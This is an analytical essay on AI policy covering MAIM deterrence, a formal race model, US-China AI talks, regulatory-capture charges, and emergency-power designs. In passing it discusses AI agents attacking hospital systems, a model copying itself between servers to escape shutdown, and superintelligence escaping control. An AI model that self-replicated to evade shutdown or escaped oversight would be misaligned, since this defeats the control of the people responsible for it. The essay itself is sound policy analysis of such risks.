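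Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, states spy on one another's AI projects. When one state seems to be seeking a monopoly, its rivals threaten to sabotage its project, and do so if the threat fails. They might start with covert operations that degrade a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this response, none tries to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

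The case for racing assumes that the leading country can win, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a visible attempt to gain an AI monopoly provokes an attack that stops it. A country following this strategy would give up that attempt but still compete by making its own chips and using AI in its economy and armed forces. It would also cooperate with rivals to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. Unlike a negotiated halt, the strategy doesn't require a signed agreement.

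MAIM is only loosely comparable to mutual assured destruction, because it has to deter the development of a weapon rather than its use. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one from outside. A government that guesses wrong might attack a rival's ordinary data centre, and the rival might take that for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a stable standoff would need work, and they suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency about what happens inside them.

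Sabotage would also be an exceptional measure. A secret agency would damage another country's property in peacetime, without approval from a court or a public vote. A physical strike would raise the same legal problem as the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed for enforcing a halt.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published as a technical report in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the pressure to cut corners on safety. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses only how much safety to adopt, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

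A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d* and has chosen safety *s*. If the other team accepts defeat, it scores *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a score of about *s* − *d*. Accepting defeat is better as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without losing its lead.

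With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the lead cuts that chance to 20 percent. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80 percent. Adding teams can also make disaster more likely. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the safety level each team chooses falls in proportion to the number of teams, unless it was already at the maximum.

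In the model, giving teams more information can, surprisingly, make disaster more likely. Consider the case of two teams with maximum enmity, whose skill levels are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they know nobody's skill level, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If they know both teams' skill levels, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so two in three races end in disaster. A leader that knows it is far ahead becomes more careful, but most leads are small, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay in front.

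Both sides can use these results. The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead allows caution. It also shows a drawback of describing the other side as an enemy whose victory would be the end of everything, because *e* measures that belief. The model treats skill as fixed, so it cannot show whether a crash programme would lengthen the American lead or only speed up China's work. Its teams also cannot negotiate, inspect or sabotage each other. The openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend might therefore do more good than the model implies, since a state that sees a rival catching up could respond in ways other than cutting its own safety.

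### When going fast stops paying

A simpler game shows what would have to change for caution to be rational. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals in an AI race, A and B, can each go fast or be careful, and higher scores are better. If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who make the race argument usually assume something like it.

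Now suppose that if both go fast, the result is a catastrophe worth 0 to each. Going fast is then no longer always A's best choice. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 0 by going fast. But both being careful is still not stable, because if B is careful, A can get 4 by going fast. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers steer at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Convincing both governments that a race would be catastrophic is therefore not enough to make them both stop, since each may press on in the hope that the other gives way.

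Both sides being careful becomes stable only if going fast *alone* is also worth less than 3. If it is worth 2, for instance, and both going fast is still worth 0, each side does best by being careful, whatever the other does. MAIM is one way to lower the payoff of going fast alone, since rivals sabotage a developer that rushes ahead.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the payoff from winning is already low, because winning carries the risks of great-power war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy at home. They start from the belief that motivates the race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they say, a state about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. A system that could defeat a great power would also be very dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. And a government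 or company that did control it could overpower its own country's democratic institutions.

They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would, and races only because it is not sure. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is both all-powerful and hard to control. It has less force against Aschenbrenner, who thinks researchers can solve the control problem given a little time, so that the lone winner still gets a payoff of about 4.

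### Sears and the pull of national security

In an earlier essay, Futerman raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner, who presents the race as a fact that well-informed people have noticed. Futerman argues that such descriptions help to produce the race. If American officials accept that superintelligence is a weapon and that China is an enemy in a contest for survival, they will act accordingly, and Chinese officials will see this.

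He relies on Nathan Sears's 2023 study of attempts to get the great powers to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. Sears looked at about ten cases, including atomic energy after 1945 (where the Baruch Plan for international control failed), biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, climate change and AI. He found that the attempts tended to fail when the powers came to see the issue as a matter of national security. When leaders think in terms of the nation rather than humanity, they ask who would lose more from a shared limit instead of treating it as protection, and they tend to prefer secrecy, deterrence and a military lead.

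Sears's pattern fits the AI debate well, but it is weaker evidence that national framing causes the failure. Hostility between states is likely to make leaders talk about national security, and it would also make cooperation likely to fail whatever words they chose. Part of the finding is also true by definition, because Sears's definition of a failed attempt includes failing to deal with the threat. The objection shows that the race argument has a drawback its advocates seldom consider, but not that a government could get cooperation simply by dropping the argument.

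### Verification and a willing rival

People who make the race argument reply that an agreement needs a rival who wants one and a way to check that both sides keep it. They can point to the first official talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, held in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

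That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, since no general wants a machine to decide whether to use them. After Trump took office, his team showed little interest in continuing the talks, according to Sullivan.

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release because hackers could exploit it, which alarmed the US and Chinese governments. In May an expert told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Within days, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A judgement that either a rival or one's own side is unwilling to talk can evidently go out of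 date quickly.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). For example, one country's AI agent might accidentally break into the other's computers, and both sides would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

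The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would need rules that neither government has published. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, Chinese officials wanted the November talks to define what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting, and decide what happens if a side fails to report.

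When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. But as VOA reported, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be harder than counting missiles, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

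Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September session, and the two governments scheduled the next round for November 27 (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

Nothing the United States and China have announced would slow AI development in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Advocates of the race are therefore right that no verified agreement is available now. But they usually present China as the unwilling party, and the record of 2026 is less one-sided. Xi called publicly for coordination on AI risks, while Trump rejected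 international regulation and his Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi's call may not show that China would accept limits, since a country that is behind gains most when the country ahead slows down. The United States could test China's willingness by proposing a limit that inspectors can check, such as a cap on the largest training runs, and seeing whether China accepts the inspectors.

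## The case that emergency claims serve those who make them

Halting AI and racing ahead with it would each give someone new power or money. A developer that warns of extinction might get rules that keep competitors out, and an official who warns of Chinese superintelligence might get a larger budget and less interference from the courts. Sceptics from different political traditions think these rewards explain much of the talk of emergency. Free-market economists worry about monopoly, critics of the technology industry worry about the people AI already harms, and civil libertarians worry about how governments change the law when they are frightened.

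### How firms gain from regulation

*Regulatory capture* means that regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. The standard theory comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries demand. The state can compel people, and firms would like it to compel their competitors. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler thought an industry could seek four things from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for its product or promote complements to it, and fixed prices. Firms usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, since newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

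Industries often win these contests because each person on the losing side loses so little. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $1 a year and gives each of ten firms $10 million a year. No household would spend an afternoon studying the rule to save a dollar, but each firm could profitably hire lobbyists. Ten firms can also agree on a plan much more easily than 100 million households can.

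Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that US states in the 1930s restricted heavy trucks more where railways hauled freight over short distances, where trucks competed with them. But Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that states with longer rail hauls are thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

The theory also fits badly with how regulation often begins. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's work, points out in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that American industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. He adds that once an agency exists, the firms it regulates usually have a lot of influence over what it does. If he is right, an AI regulator that safety campaigners won against the companies' wishes could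 still end up serving the companies' interests.

A useful rule can also protect large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. Many small American banks closed because of the cost of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banking safer.

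### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere campaigners and self-interested firms can back the same rule. His example was the laws in parts of the United States that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for one day each week. The two groups never had to meet. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public and accept rewards from the bootleggers in private.

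A licence to train powerful models is the AI rule that best fits Yandle's story. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favoured a new agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, though he added that he did not want to slow down small start-ups. Suppose a licence required $50 million a year of testing, security and legal work. A company with $7 billion in revenue would spend less than 1 percent of its revenue on this, while a start-up with $20 million could not afford to apply. The large company would face fewer rivals and could charge more. Safety campaigners might have wanted the licence for good reasons, and it might prevent accidents, but it would still leave a few firms in control of the market.

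Whether those who make emergency claims gain from a rule depends on its details. Bootleggers gained from a ban on selling alcohol, but an effective ban on drinking it would have ruined them. Large AI developers could likewise gain from a licence they can afford, but hardly from the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher propose, which would end the most ambitious part of their business. Capture theory therefore gives much more reason to distrust a developer that asks for licensing than campaigners who want to stop the developers altogether.

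### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of this kind came from the White House. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

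David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on October 14. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Capture theory more easily supports the second accusation, because keeping up with a different AI law in every state takes a large legal department, which a start-up with ten employees doesn't have.

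Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller answer, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said the company preferred a single federal standard but had backed California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

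The exemption is a good answer for SB 53, because it reverses the usual effect of a costly rule by making only the large firms pay. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic earns revenue from start-ups that build products on its models but loses revenue to those that train competing models. Stigler's theory predicts that a firm will want to help the first kind and hinder the second.

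Sacks was also complaining about state laws in general, not only SB 53. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei said would have blocked them without creating a federal rule to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so opposition to it went far beyond one company, and "principally responsible" looks like an exaggeration. Neither man offered much evidence about motive. A company might propose an exemption for small firms because it wants to protect them, or because it expects to face this accusation.

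Anthropic kept looking for common ground. In December Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties, and Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei and Trump agreed on the importance of winning the AI race. Sceptics can examine that argument for self-interest too, since the limits Amodei supports on selling chips to China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

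### Extinction as a distraction

Critics of the technology industry object instead that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI companies cause now. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blame present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and they want regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded.)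 People who imagine the danger as a machine with a will of its own may stop asking who deployed it and who profits.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, adds that the warnings promote the product. Saying that a company's software might one day kill everyone implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, which is what the company tells investors. AI Now's *The AGI Mythology* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt has argued for building more data centres despite their effect on the climate, on the grounds that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. Anyone who accepts that AGI will solve every other problem has little reason to discuss those problems with nurses, teachers or climate scientists.

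AI Now applies the same criticism to the race with China. It says both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead. It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed even by its own standards.

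Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres question the ideas of people who warn of existential risk, as well as their interests. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that people in these movements are building systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while using the language of "safety" to escape accountability. This history may help explain why some developers care so much about the distant future and so little about present workers. But it cannot show that AI is safe, because people from a tradition with an ugly past can still be right about the risks.

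Distraction is a serious worry when extinction and present harms compete for the same committee's time. But a legislature can deal with both, sometimes with the same measure. A rule that makes developers disclose how they test their models, for example, helps people worried about discrimination as well as people worried about extinction. Experiments can test whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms. The charge of flattery assumes that AI is much weaker than its makers claim, which became harder to maintain after the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

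### Mueller and the idea of general intelligence

Both emergencies rest on the concept of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that distorts policy and distracts policymakers. He thinks people who fear it wrongly assume that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited and fully general, that machines have human drives such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. If AGI in this sense is not coming, there is no deadline and no point in racing to get it first, and governments can regulate each use of AI under the laws that already cover it.

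Many AI researchers doubted part of this picture. AI Now cites a survey of nearly five hundred of them, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, that finding concerns one route to AGI rather than whether AGI is possible, and it predates the much more capable models of 2026.

Mueller's third point is the most useful against the race argument, because it adds to the doubts about how quickly software could become weapons. But someone can reject the idea of AGI and still worry about a catastrophe. An AI system good only at breaking into computers could shut down a power grid, and Bostrom's black ball could be a narrow tool for designing viruses. Barnett and Scher define superintelligence by what it can do, so their argument also depends less on a theory of intelligence than Mueller's criticism suggests.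 Without AGI, the case for treating all frontier development as one emergency is weaker, but the case for rules on particular dangerous uses is unaffected.

### Panic and the rule of law

News organisations also profit from alarm. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) borrow the term "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They argue that newspapers competed to publish the most frightening headlines about AI in 2023, and that such coverage can push politicians to adopt rules that stop useful inventions. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly.

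They list four signs of a panic:

- religious language about godlike machines or the end of the world
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology
- demands for sweeping control, such as surveillance of research or military action
- silence about the costs of those demands

The last sign is a fault in an argument, but the third is a poor test, because a sweeping measure might be right if the danger were great enough. Bostrom, for instance, discusses universal surveillance but acknowledges its dangers.

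An essay in the Winter 2025 issue of New Humanist, a British magazine, defends civil liberties against panic over AI. It argues that frightened democracies suspend freedoms and adopt emergency powers, which often outlast the fear. In a future panic, it warns, AI experts might treat public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, on the grounds that extinction is irreversible. As early signs, it cites the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up without an act of Parliament or Congress, although these can only make recommendations. It also cites a call by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues for expert agencies that can "act swiftly", which usually leaves less time for public debate. Even the European Union's AI Act, which elected politicians debated and passed, has no firm *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew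 it.

Unlike the charge of regulatory capture, this argument does not require anyone to be lying or even mistaken. A sincere scientist who is right about the danger could still frighten a government into giving the police powers that they later use against protesters. The essay still supports AI laws that are open, proportionate and easy to challenge in court, and it warns that lobbying could leave a real threat without enough regulation.

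The essay is less convincing when it suggests that preventing extinction has become a "sacred value" for some campaigners, a commitment so strong that they stop weighing costs against benefits. People can hold due process sacred in the same way. The essay also treats tyranny and an AI catastrophe as equally dangerous. That is plausible for a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not for a bad surveillance law that a later parliament could repeal.

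### What a speaker's interest proves

None of this shows that the warnings are false. An AI company can benefit from licensing and still be right that AI is dangerous. The sceptics' interests do not refute their arguments either. Sacks has a background in venture capital, and the investor Peter Thiel, who has warned that fear of AI could lead to harmful overregulation, has invested in several AI companies. The New Humanist essay rightly says that Thiel's warning deserves an answer anyway.

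A speaker's interest affects how much a listener should learn from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. If a company would warn about it whether or not it was real, the company's warning gives her no evidence, and she should stay at 10 percent. Now suppose an independent scientist would have an 80 percent chance of giving a warning if the danger were real and a 20 percent chance if it were not. That scientist's warning should raise her estimate to about 31 percent. The company's interest can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 10 percent. If the company publishes a test that other people can repeat, she no longer needs to rely on its word.

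Many who warn of extinction do not work for AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, Bengio is a university professor, and Yudkowsky wants to shut down the companies' largest projects. The worry is also older than the industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about the need to keep an "ultraintelligent" machine docile. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before Altman and others founded OpenAI. A commercial motive cannot explain how the idea began, though it might explain why companies repeat it. Independent critics can also have interests of their own, since a campaign group needs donors and an academic may enjoy fame.

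### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

The best evidence of whether speakers believe their own warnings would be what they give up. A company that believed its warnings should sometimes turn down profitable business, delay a product when a rival is close behind, or support a rule that costs it more than its competitors. If it used warnings only as a strategy, it should support rules it already meets and quietly lobby against the parts that would cost it money. Such sacrifices are not conclusive, because a company can also delay a product to advertise the product's power.

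Internal emails, board minutes and investor presentations would be harder to dismiss, because they could show whether executives describe the danger the same way when they do not expect the public to read it. The timing of warnings is also evidence. A company was probably sincere if it warned of extinction before it had anything to sell and kept doing so when the warnings hurt it, but probably not if its warnings grew stronger whenever a cheap competitor appeared.

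Similar tests apply to officials. A minister who sincerely believes in an emergency can still accept a sunset clause and review by a judge, and should be willing to say what would end the emergency. An official who calls a rival country's AI a mortal danger should also be reluctant to sell that country the chips it needs, even when the sale would please an important company.

These tests may give no clear answer, since the Baptist and the bootlegger can be the same person. Clark might be deeply afraid of AI and also work for a company that would profit from regulation. This is one reason sceptics trust procedure. An agency that has to publish its evidence, hear from smaller firms and defend its rule before a judge can catch a self-serving proposal without anyone working out what the proposal's supporters believe. But the procedure takes months or years, so this protection is least useful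 when a danger could arrive within days.

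## The case for emergency powers defined in advance

The ordinary procedures that sceptics trust to catch self-serving claims may be too slow for an emergency. A public rulemaking takes months, and AI agents could disable a hospital's computers over a weekend. Officials will respond to such an attack whether or not a law covers it. Advocates of powers defined in advance therefore want legislatures to specify in law, while people are calm, who may declare an AI emergency, what that person may then do, and when the power ends.

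Rules that define emergency powers in advance deal more with who decides, and for how long, than with the danger itself. Their advocates can therefore mostly agree with Schmitt that nobody can list future emergencies beforehand. They also do not need to think a catastrophe is likely, or even know what it would look like.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best-known design comes from the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 2001, he feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack adds repressive laws that stay in force. He thought an absolute defence of civil liberties would fail because voters would cheer a government that ignored it. He proposed giving the government harsh powers for a short time, including the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence.

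Under Ackerman's scheme, the president could act alone for at most one week if Congress is in session, or two weeks if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a simple majority voted to continue it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Ackerman calls these rising thresholds the "supermajoritarian escalator".

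He expects the rising thresholds to change how politicians behave. Right after an attack, few legislators dare to vote no. A few months later, a legislator who has already supported the emergency twice can say that the president has the situation under control and that the emergency should end. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers sparingly.

These votes would be a weak check on a president who controlled the evidence, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary. South Africa's constitution already has a simple version of the escalator and requires a 60 percent vote to extend an emergency beyond nearly four months. Ackerman does not expect Americans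 to amend their constitution, so he suggests an ordinary statute, though he admits this raises the question of whether Congress can change its own voting rules that way.

The trigger is the hardest part of the scheme to apply to AI. Ackerman would allow a declaration only after an actual attack. Security services always report serious threats, and their reports are secret, so a president who could act on a "clear and present danger" could claim one at almost any time. But Barnett and Scher fear a first disaster that leaves nobody to respond, and a law that takes effect only afterward would be useless against it. Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorism, which he thinks can cause panic and mass death without bringing down the state. He concedes that an almost unlimited grant of power may be a plausible response to a threat to the state's existence. His design therefore suits an AI attack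 on a power grid much better than the escape of a superintelligence.

### Breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross worries that emergency powers, once legal, gradually become normal. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes leaving the law unchanged. An official who believed that a disaster required breaking the law would do so and openly admit it. The public, usually through the legislature, would then decide whether to approve the act or let the official face the legal consequences. Gross argues that because the official cannot know the decision in advance, breaking the law remains risky, and the rules continue to bind everyone else.

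Gross's model has one clear advantage for AI because it works even in an emergency that no drafter imagined. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue after a terrifying attack might increase the panic and never return to legal government. The attack would also have frightened the people judging those officials.

AI adds a practical difficulty because private companies run most of the relevant computers. Suppose that during an attack, an official with no legal authority tells a cloud company to cut off a large customer. The company's lawyers may well advise it to refuse, since the customer could sue. The official would then have to send the police to a data centre, also unlawfully, while the attack continued. A statute that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an emergency order would avoid this delay.

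### Deference to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think most such designs hamper the executive, the only branch of government that can respond in time. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in an emergency because it can act quickly and secretly and usually knows more about the threat. A judge who blocks a security measure during a crisis has to guess whether it works, and people may die if the guess is wrong. They accept that executives make mistakes and abuse their powers, but doubt that judges and legislators, who know less, would correct more mistakes than they introduced.

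Speed could matter even more with AI than with terrorism. If a model were copying itself from one rented server to another, every hour of delay would leave more copies to find. If a judge took three days to write a careful opinion, a shutdown might no longer work by the time of the ruling. Rules written in 2026 might also be a poor fit for the models of 2030.

But the need for speed justifies deference to the executive for days rather than months. Ackerman lets the president act alone in the first week, so the legislative votes he proposes would not slow the initial response. By the third month, legislators have had time to hear witnesses and read reports. The executive's advantage in knowledge is also smaller with AI than in other emergencies. An intelligence agency knows far more than a judge about a terrorist cell, but it may know less about an AI model than the company that trained it.

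### Rules for an AI emergency

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier applies the idea of setting limits in advance to AI in an October 2026 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes about state governors rather than the president. Many states' emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but they often also cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Frazier fears that talk of existential risk will make officials more willing to use these powers on AI before any emergency has occurred.

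He announces four reforms but numbers only three, because his third covers the list of permitted tools as well as duration and scope. Separated out, the four are:

- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need findings that others can verify, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. Public anxiety or a developer's internal warning would not be enough.
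- **Legislative ratification.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short window, such as 14 days.
- **Limits on duration and scope.** Declarations would expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **A list of permitted tools.** The law would say which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated statutes.

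During the Covid-19 pandemic several states limited their governors' emergency powers, but only after governors had used them, which Frazier thinks made the reforms needlessly partisan. He answers the objection that emergencies need speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours. The 14-day limit could work even in states where the legislature sits for only part of the year, because the declaration lapses by default and a governor who wants to keep the powers has good reason to get the legislators back quickly.

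Frazier requires repeated votes but not larger majorities, so a governor whose party controls the legislature might renew an emergency for years. Ackerman's escalator would prevent that. However, Frazier's trigger is better suited to AI because a legislature could let the independent body certify a danger it found in testing, before anyone was hurt. The body would need real access to the model, which currently usually depends on the developer's cooperation.

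In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a statute that would let the federal government block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism. In the same month, the US government issued an export-control order against his company, Anthropic. Favouritism is a particular worry because there are so few frontier developers. An aircraft safety rule covers a whole industry, but an order against one model harms one company and helps its competitors. An official could block a critic's model and clear an equally risky one from a political ally. A statute can make this harder by requiring the same tests for every developer, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal.

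Amodei's proposal invites the suspicion that large companies usually face when they ask for regulation. But it would expose Anthropic to more risk than most other firms, because a government looking for dangerous models would start with the most capable ones.

### A withdrawal order, day by day

To see how Ackerman's timetable might work for AI, suppose that agents running on one company's model disable the computer systems of several hospitals, and the president orders the company to withdraw the model from all customers. Congress is in session and has adopted the timetable for such orders. Assume that both chambers must approve each extension, all members vote, the first approval lasts two months, and a month is 30 days.

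| Day | Share of votes needed to continue | House (of 435) | Senate (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the president acts alone | – | – |
| 7 | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| 67 | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| 127 | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| 187, then every 60 days | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

During the first week the company switches off the model and the hospitals restore their systems. The order passes easily on day 7, since hardly anyone wants to defend the model so soon after the attack. The opposition-led committees then spend two months reading the incident reports, while the company develops a fix and an independent laboratory tests it. If the fix works, the president struggles to find 261 votes on day 67, and the model goes back on sale.

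If the fix fails, the order probably survives day 67. By day 127, 31 senators can end it, and by day 187, 21 can, even if the other 79 think it is still necessary. The rising threshold is awkward here because a dangerous model does not become safer while it is switched off. The president could not avoid the vote by issuing a new order the next day, because under Ackerman's rules a new emergency would also need 80 percent at first. That threshold would fall only gradually, to 70 percent after two months and so on.

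By then, however, Congress has had six months to pass an ordinary law against the model. Such a law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. So from day 127, passing a law takes fewer votes than prolonging the emergency. The timetable gives the government time to act on an urgent danger, then encourages it to deal with a lasting one through ordinary legislation.

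Ackerman would also compensate innocent people for their time in detention. A similar rule for AI could require the government to pay the company for lost sales if its model turned out not to have caused the attack. That would give officials a reason to check before ordering a withdrawal. But no timetable helps if attackers already have their own copy of the model.

### What to prepare before a crisis

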